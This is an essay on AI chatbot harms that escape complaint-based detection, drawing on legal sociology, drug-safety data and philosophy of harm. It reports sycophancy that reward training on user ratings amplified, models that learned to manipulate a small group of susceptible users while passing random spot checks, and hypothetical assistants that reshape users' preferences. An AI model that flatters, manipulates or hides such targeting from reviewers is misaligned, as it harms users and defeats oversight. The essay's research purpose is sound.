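# AI harms that users do not notice or report, and how they can be detected

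## How a harm becomes a complaint and where it can drop out

Some people come to harm through using AI chatbots for work, study, health questions, personal advice or company. The companies that run the chatbots, and their regulators, learn of many of these harms from users, who press a thumbs-down button, write to customer support, post a conversation online, complain to a regulator or sue. This method, complaint-based detection, is cheap, covers millions of conversations and can reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for. But it works only if the harmed person completes several steps in order, and people often stop before the last one. Some never start because the harm is unperceived, meaning that they do not recognise it as a harm while it is happening.

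Sociologists of law were studying this gap long before chatbots existed. Courts, too, deal only with the injuries that somebody brings to them.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divided the path from injury to complaint into naming, blaming and claiming. The path begins with what they call an unperceived injurious experience, as when people living downwind of a nuclear test site have cancer and do not yet know it. Naming occurs when a person recognises that an experience has injured her. Blaming occurs when she holds another person or organisation at fault and believes that something might be done about it. Claiming occurs when she voices the grievance to whoever she thinks is responsible and asks for a remedy. For years, shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that they would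 have trouble breathing after a decade in the trade. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a ground for compensation, only when they stopped taking this for granted.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for advice about quarrels with her sister. Over four months the chatbot takes her side every time, her messages to her sister grow harsher, and the sister stops calling. To name the harm, she has to see the break as a loss rather than as overdue. She then has to trace it to the chatbot's advice, even though her sister's temper and her own are much more obvious explanations. Finally, she has to find a way to report it and decide that reporting is worth the effort. Blaming in the 1981 sense includes a judgment of fault, but for detection it is enough that she connects the harm she has noticed to the AI system that contributed to it, a step usually called attribution.

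According to Felstiner and colleagues, most harms that never become complaints drop out early. People do not perceive the injury, or they perceive it and blame nobody, or they complain to friends but never to the party responsible. People who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury, and less likely to speak up if they do. There are signs of this among chatbot users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of what users write about flattering chatbots, found some who blamed users themselves and one who described coming to accept the flattery out of loneliness. The analysis covers only people who noticed the flattery and chose to write about it, so it gives no count of those who did not.

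Surveys in other fields give some idea of how much drops out after naming. Best and Andreasen's *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases*, based on telephone interviews with 2,419 people in 34 cities in 1975, found that households had complained about roughly a third of the problems they perceived. Interviewers also asked buyers who called a purchase satisfactory or somewhat satisfactory how it could have been better, and in about one case in six the buyer then described a real problem. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, surveyed American retail and food service workers and found that 38% had experienced violations of labour standards. Of those, 26.5% complained, mostly to management, and 1.4% reported to a state or federal agency, so an agency that relied on complaints would hear from about one affected worker in seventy. This figure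 does not carry over directly to chatbot users, who have less reason to fear the retaliation that keeps some workers from complaining.

Complaints would still be a fair guide to where harms occur if the same fraction of every kind of harm dropped out before becoming a complaint. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* compared industries and found that actual compliance with the law explained only a relatively small part of how much their workers complained.

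Surveys can find harms that people noticed but kept to themselves. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* (Fitzgerald and Dickins, 1981) points out that surveys cannot record many of the injuries that people did not perceive. Asking questions can also change what the researcher wants to measure. For example, a shipyard worker who answers questions about his breathing may begin to think of himself as ill.

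### From harmed users to expected reports

The three steps turn naturally into a multiplication:

expected reports = users × share harmed × P(notice) × P(attribute) × P(report)

Each probability applies only to people who completed the previous step. For example, P(attribute) is the chance that someone who has noticed the harm connects it to the AI system. A hypothetical service has one million users and causes two harms. Harm A might be abusive replies, which hardly anyone could miss. Harm B might be a slight but consistent bias in the service's advice.

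| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Users harmed | 10,000 (1%) | 50,000 (5%) |
| of whom notice | 9,000 (0.9) | 1,000 (0.02) |
| of whom attribute it to the chatbot | 7,200 (0.8) | 300 (0.3) |
| of whom report it | 360 (0.05) | 15 (0.05) |

Harm B is five times as common as Harm A but generates only 1/24 as many complaints. A company that judged the two harms by complaint counts would underestimate Harm B relative to Harm A by a factor of 120.

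Making reporting easier does little about this. If a better button doubles P(report), the company receives 720 reports of Harm A and 30 of Harm B, and the ratio between them stays the same. Even if every user who had connected Harm B to the chatbot reported it, the company would receive 300 reports from 50,000 harmed people. Felstiner and colleagues similarly suspected that legal aid and small claims courts, which help at the last stage, benefit people who have already recognised their injury and may widen the gap between them and everyone else.

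The formula also leaves out mistaken reports. If one unharmed user in 10,000 wrongly reports Harm B, that adds 95 false reports to the 15 true ones. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) include mistaken reports in a formal model of incident reporting. To work out a group's actual rate of harm from its reports, they have to assume that harmed people report more often than unharmed people.

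Epidemiologists have long used the same multiplication in reverse to estimate infections from reported cases. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example that starts from 1,000 reported cases. If the authorities receive reports of only 55% of the patients who seek care, about 1,800 sought it. If 60% of people with symptoms seek care, about 3,000 had symptoms. If 90% of infections cause symptoms, there were about 3,300 infections. The last correction covers people who never see a doctor because they do not know they are infected, the medical equivalent of users who do not notice a harm.

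Such corrections can show that one harm is far more common than another with a similar count. American surveillance counted 811 illnesses from the bacterium *Clostridium perfringens* and 779 from invasive *Listeria*. After adjustment, *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues, 2025) estimated 889,000 foodborne illnesses a year from *C. perfringens* and 1,250 from invasive *Listeria*. Invasive *Listeria* infection is so severe that most patients get a diagnosis, whereas the *C. perfringens* count came only from reported outbreaks of an illness that passes quickly. The *C. perfringens* estimate is very uncertain (19,300 to about 3.1 million), but even its lower end is about fifteen times the *Listeria* estimate.

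Working backwards like this requires the probabilities, which the reports do not contain. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied what residents of New York and Chicago report to their city, such as damaged street trees. They proved that counts of reported incidents alone cannot distinguish a neighbourhood with few problems from one whose residents seldom report them. However, several people often report the same fallen tree. The first report establishes that the incident exists, and they used the pace of later reports to estimate how readily people in that area report. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others. A private conversation with a chatbot usually has only one witness, so this method mostly cannot be used there.

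Reports can be more informative when the question is which group of users suffers most from a particular harm. Suppose a group's share of the reports is 1.75 times its share of the users. If its members file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average user, the reasoning of Dai and colleagues implies that the group's true rate of harm is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. This inference requires a limit on how much the number of reports per harm can vary. Between Harm A and Harm B, the number of reports per harmed user differs by a factor of 120, and a limit that high would make the inference worthless.

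### Which harms escape, and at which step

Some effects never reach the naming stage because the user likes them. Users often enjoy a chatbot's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with, flatter or validate them more than the facts warrant. They also often enjoy relying on a chatbot a little more each month for decisions and company. A user may be aware of the change and approve of it, which makes it an endorsed effect. Felstiner and colleagues define an injurious experience as one that the person herself disvalues, so by their definition an endorsed effect is not an injury, though others dispute this.

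Naming also fails when the user can't see anything wrong. This happens with covert persuasion, meaning influence whose presence or aim is hidden from the person, and with subtle errors, such as a plausible summary that leaves out the one important exception or code with a security hole. Best and Andreasen set aside similar consumer problems at the start of their survey because buyers could hardly discern them, and gave unsafe car design and unnecessary surgery as examples. Other harms can be seen only by comparing users' conversations. A user who gets worse career advice than other people with the same qualifications sees only her own conversation, which may look fine.

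Delayed harms can go unreported because users fail to attribute them to the AI. A programmer who has let a chatbot write his code for two years may well notice that he struggles without it, but he may put this down to age, tiredness or a harder project. The longer the delay, the more other explanations are possible.

Some people cannot report a harm themselves, including those who have died. Someone in a psychotic episode may have lost insight, the clinical term for the ability to recognise one's own beliefs or state as signs of illness, in which case they cannot name the harm. A young child may know that something is wrong but not know whom to tell. In these cases, any report to the company or the authorities usually comes from a parent, partner or friend, if someone was close enough to see what happened.

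One harm can belong to several of these classes. Dependence may be welcome at first, and show its costs only years later.

### Ratings that point the wrong way

Positive ratings can distort the data more than missing complaints do, because they can cause a harm to be counted as a success. When a user enjoys a flattering but misleading answer and presses thumbs-up, the model appears to be doing better, and the effect grows the more often this happens. Anyone who knows that complaints are incomplete can try to correct for the missing ones, but a thumbs-up alone doesn't show whether the answer was good or harmful.

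Ratings also shape the next version of the model. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually put it through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things these scores cover. Users rate only a tiny fraction of answers, so a developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would react to any answer.

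*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts, then used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them from real users, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also started saying goodbye when there was no need to, because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so a warm answer with a mistake in it could score as well as a correct one.

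In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI had released it because users in a small test seemed to like it, although a few expert testers felt that something was off. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI thinks that several changes combined to cause the shift and that user feedback probably amplified it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found a similar bias in ratings from people hired to compare answers, which partly favour sycophantic replies.

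A good average rating can also hide harm to a small group of users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, as few as 2% of whom were open to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. This shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, and that someone checking a random sample of conversations would mostly find good behaviour. Because the users were simulated, the results do not show how often this happens in real products.

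### Studies that do not wait for complaints

The alternative is outcome tracking, which means measuring people's health, skills or relationships over time, whether or not they complain. Most outcome tracking uses one of two study designs.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to a chatbot or no chatbot, or to one version or another. This makes the groups alike on average in every other respect, including ones nobody thought of, so any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from what was assigned. In Meta's test of its heart-trained models, Han and colleagues assigned users to the versions at random, so the test established that the training caused the extra hearts. The team would have had to measure separately whether those users were better off a month later.

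A cohort study follows the same people for months or years and records what they do and how they fare. The British studies of stomach infections that Gibbons and colleagues describe contacted participants every week by e-mail or prepaid postcard and asked anyone who had been ill for a stool sample. This let researchers count illnesses that no doctor saw. Cohort studies suit delayed harms, which most trials are too short to detect. But participants choose their own exposure, which can make cause hard to establish. If lonely people use chatbots more than others do, heavy use will correlate with loneliness even if chatbots have no effect on it.

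Both designs often report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people normally differ. If scores on a loneliness questionnaire have an SD of 10 points and chatbot users end up 1 point lonelier than the comparison group, the effect is 0.1 SD. With bell-shaped scores, this small effect moves a person from the middle of the range to about the 54th percentile, too little for anyone to notice in themselves. It can still matter across a million users. Suppose that a score two SDs above the average marks severe loneliness. About 2.3% of people start above that line, and if everyone shifts by 0.1 SD, the share rises to about 2.9%, or roughly 6,000 more people. Each of them would already have been close to the line and would have little reason to suspect the chatbot.

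## Whether effects that users welcome or never notice are harms

A trial or cohort study can show that a chatbot changed its users. Whether the change was bad for them is a separate question, which is hardest to answer when they like the change or never find out about it. Philosophers have long argued about such cases, mostly using examples that don't involve computers.

An invented user, Ruth, makes their answers easier to compare. Ruth used to see friends twice a week and rated her happiness at 6 out of 10. Then she began spending most evenings with a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner. A year later, she rates her happiness at 7 and sees friends twice a month. She says she prefers her life this way, so the change is an endorsed effect.

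### Worse off than what?

The usual starting point is the comparative account of harm. As Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it, an event is harmful overall for a person if she is better off in the closest possible world without the event than she is as a result of it. The closest possible world is roughly the way things would have gone if the event had not happened and everything else had stayed as similar as possible. The account amounts to a subtraction:

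harm = well-being without the event − well-being with the event

Ruth's rise from 6 to 7 does not settle whether the chatbot harmed her, because it doesn't show how happy she would have been without it. Suppose for now that happiness is all that matters. If boredom would have driven her to join a choir and she would have reached 8, the chatbot harmed her by one point. If she would have sunk to 5, it helped her by two. Some philosophers understand harm differently. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) defends comparing people with how they were before, and describes a rival view on which being badly off is itself a harm, whatever the alternative.

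Comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise suits researchers, because the control group in a randomised trial provides an estimate of the alternative. But that estimate is an average, so we cannot tell from it what Ruth's own year would have been like.

The account has trouble with omissions. Ruth would be better off if a stranger gave her a thousand pounds, yet a stranger who keeps his money does not harm her. Similarly, a chatbot that never suggests phoning a friend may only be failing to help. The account also has trouble with pre-emption, where a second cause would have done the same damage anyway. If Ruth would otherwise have downloaded a rival chatbot with identical effects, she is no worse off for having this one, and each company could use the other as its excuse. Hanna defends the account on both points. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, thinks the defence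 fails and that both problems arise because the account cannot accommodate our unstated ideas about well-being.

The philosopher Adam Wingårdh makes a broader objection, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He argues that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that he would not have been. If so, there may be no fact about how Ruth's year would have gone. A trial could still show that people with the chatbot did worse on average than people without it. The comparative account remains in use partly because no alternative has replaced it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called attempts to explain the nature of harm "a mess" and thought that no alternative had caught on.

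### Can something harm a person who never feels it?

The subtraction needs a measure of well-being, and one old view is that only experience counts. Pomona College's *Death Notes for December 1*, from a philosophy class, discuss whether cigarettes can be bad for a smoker who does not know that they cause cancer. A follower of the Roman poet Lucretius, who argued that death is nothing to fear, would answer that the cancer or its pain is bad and that cigarettes are bad because they cause it. Similarly, if a chatbot makes a user lonelier, she feels lonelier whether or not she knows why. Most unperceived harms therefore count as harms even on this view. It excludes only effects that never make anyone feel worse, such as flattery that the user believes for the rest of her life. Most of the students agreed with Lucretius that such effects cannot be bad for a person.

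Nagel (1970), in *Death*, disagrees with the view that what you don't know can't hurt you. It implies that a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back suffers no misfortune as long as he never finds out. Nagel thinks people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because being betrayed is already bad. If betrayal were bad only because people suffer when they learn of it, their unhappiness would be hard to make sense of.

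Another of Nagel's examples, which bears on dependence, is an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies all his remaining wishes, and he does not mind his condition. Nagel still considers it a severe misfortune for him, because it befalls the person he was and could still have been. A lawyer who can no longer write an argument without a chatbot, and is happy about it, has lost something of the same kind. But her loss is much smaller and probably reversible, and she can still judge her own situation, so her contentment is better evidence than his about whether a harm has occurred.

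Nagel also recognizes that a missed possibility is not always a misfortune. Blindness, for example, is not a misfortune for a mole. How much Ruth has lost depends on what she could have done instead. She had friends to visit, whereas a housebound man who knows nobody may have given up only time watching television.

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a tank in which electrodes give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While inside, you believe that everything is really happening. He expects readers to refuse to spend their lives there. His reasons include that we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them, and that we want to be a certain sort of person. In a 1989 version, he adds that few of us would wish our children a happy life that rested on deceptions they never detected, such as critics pretending to admire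 their work while snickering behind their backs.

That later example resembles a chatbot that calls every poem brilliant. It has less force against Ruth, who knows that her companion is software. Nozick also accepts that the machine's pleasures might be fine in limited doses, and Ruth spends only evenings with her chatbot. It is also unclear how much the thought experiment establishes. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares the passage to a Rorschach test, because different readers find different arguments in it. Some people may refuse the tank only because they are attached to their current lives.

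### Getting what one wants

Many economists measure well-being by whether people get what they want. By this measure, the betrayed man in Nagel's case is worse off, whatever he feels, because he wants loyal friends and does not have them. Whether Ruth's evenings with the chatbot are good for her also depends on what she wants, and she wants to spend them that way.

People's wants adjust to their circumstances. Wants that have shrunk to fit what is available are called adaptive preferences. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the philosopher Jon Elster, takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people who have lived for years in poverty or subjection often learn to want little, so a survey of their satisfaction would understate what they lack. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who worked with Sen, responded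 by listing what everyone should be able to do and be, whether or not they ask for it.

One item on Nussbaum's list is affiliation, which includes living with other people and caring about them. Her standard is whether people are able to do these things, and adults may choose not to. So Ruth loses nothing on the list by staying at home, as long as she could still call a friend and go out. If her friends have stopped answering, she has lost that ability, and her satisfaction does not make up for it.

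Whether Ruth's preference is a case of sour grapes depends on its history. It would be if her friends had children and stopped inviting her, and she then decided that she had never much liked company, but not if she had plenty of invitations and found that she preferred the chatbot. Elster also distinguished wants that shrink without our noticing from wants that we deliberately train, as someone might teach herself to enjoy cheap food. None of these ideas fits chatbots exactly. Sen's examples involve people with too few options, whereas a chatbot gives Ruth one more. Unusually, this new option can talk to her, and it may change what she wants while she is using it.

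### Influence that leaves a person no worse off

A company might secretly influence its users and leave them no worse off, or even better off. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that this can still be an injury to them. They distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which appeals openly to a person's judgment, and from coercion, which leaves her only one acceptable option. Someone robbed at gunpoint knows why she is handing over the money, whereas a manipulated person does not fully understand why she acted, because the influence was hidden.

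Their main example is a martini lover who should not drink. In one version, friends put fine martinis in front of him and he gives in. They have tempted him, but the decision was his because he could see what they were doing. In the other, friends who know that he worries about his weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He decides not to drink, which he admits is the better choice, but his friends have still manipulated him.

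Susser and colleagues say the damage was to his autonomy, his capacity to make choices for reasons that he recognises and endorses as his own. They think his autonomy was damaged even if he would have stayed sober anyway. To explain why, they cite the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose the furniture for his own flat even though a decorator might do it better. Some later research on chat records uses a similar idea, looking for value judgments and actions that are not the user's own.

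It is hard to tell whether a given person has been manipulated, so Susser and colleagues prefer to examine the influencer's conduct. They ask whether the influencer tried to hide the influence, targeted individuals and meant to exploit their weaknesses. For a chatbot, some of the evidence would be in the company's design documents and training records, where investigators could look for it even if no user had complained.

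Some philosophers do not think manipulation has to be hidden, and count blatant guilt trips as manipulative. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, describes manipulation as sometimes hidden but always careless, which roughly means that the manipulator does not care whether the influence helps the other person see good reasons. Suppose that whenever Ruth says goodnight, the chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her. She can see the guilt trip, so by the standard of Susser and colleagues the message alone may not manipulate her. But if the company chose that message because tests showed that it kept people talking longer, and did not tell her, the most important part of the influence is hidden. Klenk's description fits even more easily, because a system that learns whatever prolongs conversations can be careless in this sense without having any intentions.

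If a hidden influence leaves Ruth better off, saying that the company wronged her is clearer than saying that it harmed her. A study of outcomes would not detect this wrong, however long it ran.

### The case for leaving Ruth alone

A defender of Ruth's choice can accept all the facts about her and still deny that the change is a harm. She is an adult who knows what she gave up, and unlike any researcher, she has lived both ways. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that her own good is not a sufficient reason. People depend on spouses, accountants and satellite navigation, and a novelist or a nun may see little of her old friends, but hardly anyone calls these things harms. Perhaps Ruth's friends were dull or unkind, and the chatbot gave her a reason to stop pretending they weren't.

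Researchers can mistake their own preferences for findings, because they choose what a study measures and how to label the results. If they value dinner parties, for example, they may record that users hold fewer of them and call this "social harm". Other researchers could count the same decline as relief from social pressure.

A researcher might answer that Ruth would choose differently if she were thinking clearly. Economists use the term "purified preferences" for what people would want without errors and biases. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises this approach for assuming that inside each fallible person is a rational one with settled preferences. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) similarly argues that the approach conflicts with behavioural economics' own finding that people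 have no stable ranking of their options.

Deciding what counts as an error also requires a theory of rationality, and experts disagree about which theory is right. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and whom a nudge would steer towards £200. She prefers to keep the £60 because she cares much less about herself in old age than about herself now. Some theorists consider this irrational and would correct for it, while others consider it a permissible preference. Pettigrew also notes that some people would rather make their own mistakes than be steered away from them.

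These objections count strongly against banning Ruth's chatbot but much less against studying it. The IEA (2024), a free-market think tank, distinguishes classical paternalism, which uses coercion to override people's preferences for their own good, from a newer kind that arranges their options to help them do what they want. Studying a chatbot's effects and telling people about them is not paternalism of either kind. It makes a choice like Ruth's better informed, and so more clearly her own. Respect for adults' choices is no reason to ignore effects that users never notice, because nobody chose those effects. Mill also excluded children from his principle.

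Leaving Ruth alone would not free her from influence either, if the company is already testing which replies keep her talking. But the complaint about researchers' tastes seems to me correct, though limited.

A study can largely answer this objection by reporting evenings spent with friends directly, alongside happiness scores, and letting readers judge the trade-off.

### Would she object if she knew?

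Several tests rely on the user's own judgment to try to avoid imposing outsiders' values. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein proposed the best known one for nudges, which are changes in how options appear that steer people without removing any option. A nudge passes if the people it steers end up better off as judged by themselves. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) admits the criterion is ambiguous. It works when people had a clear preference beforehand, or when they are struggling with self-control, as Ruth would be if she kept planning to go out but kept staying in. It works less well when the nudge itself produces the preference, because people may then be content with whichever outcome they got.

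The simplest version is to tell users about the influence and see whether they object. One experiment, covered later, did something similar by looking at what shoppers chose after learning they had been steered. Ruth's reaction would depend on what she is told. She may not mind that the company makes money from long conversations, since she knew it was a business. But she may be furious to learn that it picked the goodnight message because lonely people find it hard to ignore, and still want to keep the chatbot. Her anger would be evidence that the company wronged her, but not that her year went badly.

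Pettigrew describes an idealised version of the test, in which the person has all the evidence, unlimited time and no biases. Nobody can run that version, and anyone who imagines its result has to decide what counts as a bias, which raises the dispute about the pension again. In either version, the chatbot has already influenced the person who answers.

### Does she regret it, and would she once have agreed?

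Asking users about regret is easy and can reveal delayed harms that they did not see at the time, but a lack of regret is much weaker evidence that no harm occurred. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

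Carroll and colleagues also give an example with numbers. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob values each showing at −100, and the converted Bob values it at +100. Over three rounds, the total depends on whose judgment counts:

| Who judges | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
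| Bob as he is in each round | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

The middle row applies to a system that learns from clicks as they happen, so converting Bob produces a net gain by the third round. The bottom row applies if Bob is asked at the end whether he has any regrets. On that test, converting him scores better from the first round, and the influence that changed him most gets the best score.

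A user's earlier self is not always a safer guide, because it can be wrong, and a standard that always defers to it would count against good changes as well as bad ones. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who holds unhealthy beliefs when he starts using a therapy chatbot. If the chatbot serves only the preferences he arrived with, it will encourage those beliefs, although he might have come to question them. Following earlier wishes can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but hates it once he becomes one.

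*Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014) explains why neither the earlier nor the later self has obvious authority. Suppose you could become a vampire, and all your friends who have done so say it is wonderful. You cannot know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and by then you will have a vampire's preferences. Paul thinks that having a first child is similar. A woman who wants no children may have excellent evidence that she would be delighted with motherhood once she had a child. If she acts on it, she gives up her current preferences in favour of those she would have as a mother. Pettigrew adds that if a government nudged her into parenthood, she would later be glad of it, so the nudge would pass Thaler and Sunstein's test even though it seems plainly illegitimate.

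A year ago, Ruth would probably have found a chatbot companion embarrassing. That may have been good sense, or the prejudice of someone who had never tried one. She also never faced a single decision that her earlier self could have approved or refused. She stayed in one evening, then another, and ended up seeing her friends a quarter as often without ever choosing to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* makes the same point about love, which can transform people through many steps, such as a coffee or a dinner, none of which is transformative alone.

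Requiring both selves to agree is too strict. Carroll and colleagues examine a rule under which every version of a person must find the system's influence at least as good as no influence. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. In Ruth's case, her old embarrassment would be enough to rule out a year that she enjoyed. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards, including this one, and each either encouraged influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that it could rule out useful help.

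### Does an independent measure get worse?

The remaining option is to measure something that does not depend on Ruth's approval. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, suggest that measures of welfare might settle cases in which people would be happy either way, though they warn that different goods may not be comparable. Ruth's case has this problem because her happiness rose by a point while her evenings with friends fell from about eight a month to two, and the data do not show how to weigh one change against the other. Choosing one measure as decisive would raise the objection about researchers' tastes again.

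The test is most useful for outcomes that almost everyone agrees are bad, such as suicide attempts, psychiatric admissions, serious debt or a missed cancer diagnosis. If these became more common among users than in a fair comparison group, the users' satisfaction would be a weak defence. Time with friends is harder to interpret, because some of its benefits come later. Ruth may not miss her friends this year, but she may need them if she falls ill or the company shuts the chatbot down. Researchers would have to follow people like her for long enough to see whether they still have friends who help when something like this happens.

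## What user reports and feedback forms catch

Following people like Ruth takes years and is expensive, whereas user reports arrive every day. But nobody can tell from the reports alone how much harm goes unreported. Drug safety researchers have measured this gap for side effects.

### How many drug reactions go unreported

Drug regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, pharmacists and patients volunteer accounts of suspected reactions. Measuring how many reactions this misses requires a second count, from a place where somebody checks every patient. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes a review of such studies by Hazell and Shakir. Each study measured the percentage of reactions found by monitoring in hospitals or general practices that nobody had reported to the authorities. The median was about 94%.

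Severe reactions can go unreported too. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin come away. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and its monitoring programme received reports of only 4%. Hardly anyone could have failed to notice these reactions, so most must have been missed at a step after that.

*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of underreporting for a glaucoma eye drop made by the researchers' employer. Over five and a half years, the company sold about 195 million daily doses in Latin America and the Caribbean and received 75 voluntary reports of reactions. In a separate programme in Peru, staff telephoned 246 patients three times over 60 days and recorded 94 reactions.

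voluntary reports: 75 / 195,334,179 doses × 10,000 = 0.0038 reactions per 10,000 doses

telephone follow-up: 94 / 14,760 doses × 10,000 = 63.7 reactions per 10,000 doses

If patients elsewhere reacted as often as those in Peru, the company received about one report for every 16,600 reactions. This figure is rough because the telephone programme was small and customers may not have used every dose they bought. Even if the true reporting rate was 100 times higher, more than 99% of reactions would have gone unreported.

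The two methods also recorded different reactions. Eye irritation made up 81% of the reactions in the telephone programme but only 25% of the voluntary reports. Every reaction in the telephone programme was mild, whereas 18 of the 75 voluntary reports described moderate or severe ones. People mostly did not report mild effects that the leaflet had told them to expect. However, the voluntary reports covered 36 kinds of reaction, and the telephone programme only 11. The drug may not have caused some of the extra ones, but a rare reaction is unlikely to occur among the programme's 246 patients, and voluntary reports can come from anyone who uses the drug.

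*Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies. Ten found ignorance (11% to 73% of respondents), which includes failing to recognise a reaction as well as not knowing that patients can report one. Six found complacency (15% to 36%), mostly a belief that only safe drugs reach the market. Six found lethargy (4% to 17%), where patients thought reporting was too much work or kept putting it off. A shorter form would help with lethargy, but not with a reaction that the patient mistakes for something else. Doctors can also be unsure of the cause, and Aung and colleagues cite research in which 66% of physicians gave this as a reason for not reporting.

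Unlike patients, chatbot users have no leaflet listing the known side effects and no doctor who asks about them at the next appointment. They therefore probably report an even smaller share of the harms they suffer than patients do, although we cannot tell from the drug figures how much smaller.

### What the forms ask, and what happens next

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay, reviewed 40 products with AI features, most of them popular. Eight had no way to give feedback about the AI. When a form listed problems to choose from, it always included quality issues such as accuracy, relevance and tone, but only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content. Some products left these last options off the first screen. Others had a separate "Report" option elsewhere, which a user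 who pressed thumbs-down might never see.

Many of the forms collected feedback on a single answer, and few let users comment on a whole conversation. This can make harms that build up slowly harder to report. The woman whose chatbot took her side against her sister for four months could have rated any of its answers, but each one might have looked reasonable on its own.

Frik and colleagues also tested a prototype form with 13 eBay users. They asked each person to imagine a particular problem, such as a biased or offensive answer, and to show how they would tell the company about it. Some of those imagining serious problems skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which they saw as a simple vote, and looked for customer support or a way to report the problem. Participants tended to read "unsafe" as meaning physical danger. They also doubted that they could judge whether something broke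 privacy or copyright law.

The researchers told participants what had gone wrong, so the test began after the naming step. It shows how to raise P(report) among people who already know they have a problem. A good list of options may also help a little with naming, since users may not know which harms to look for until they see them on a form.

The response to one report affects whether a user sends another. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. The few who had tried to report harm described blame, deflection or silence. One user's companion developed a sexual fetish the user had not asked for. Neither customer support nor tips from other users stopped it, and the user deleted the companion after two or three weeks. The same user said that a lead developer responded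 to people who raised problems in online forums by suggesting that they must have prompted the behaviour themselves. Another interviewee said a moderator at Replika, a companion app, sent them a "wall of legalese" and suggested that they had probably tried to get around the app's restrictions.

These are one-sided accounts from a few people, so they do not show how often companies respond like this. But a user who is told she caused the problem may well believe it and not complain again. Complaining publicly can also lead to abuse. One interviewee received death threats and rape threats after posting a screenshot of a conversation with a companion. The interviewees who recognised harms generally kept using their companions, so a company cannot take continued use as a sign that nothing is wrong.

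### What people post on Reddit

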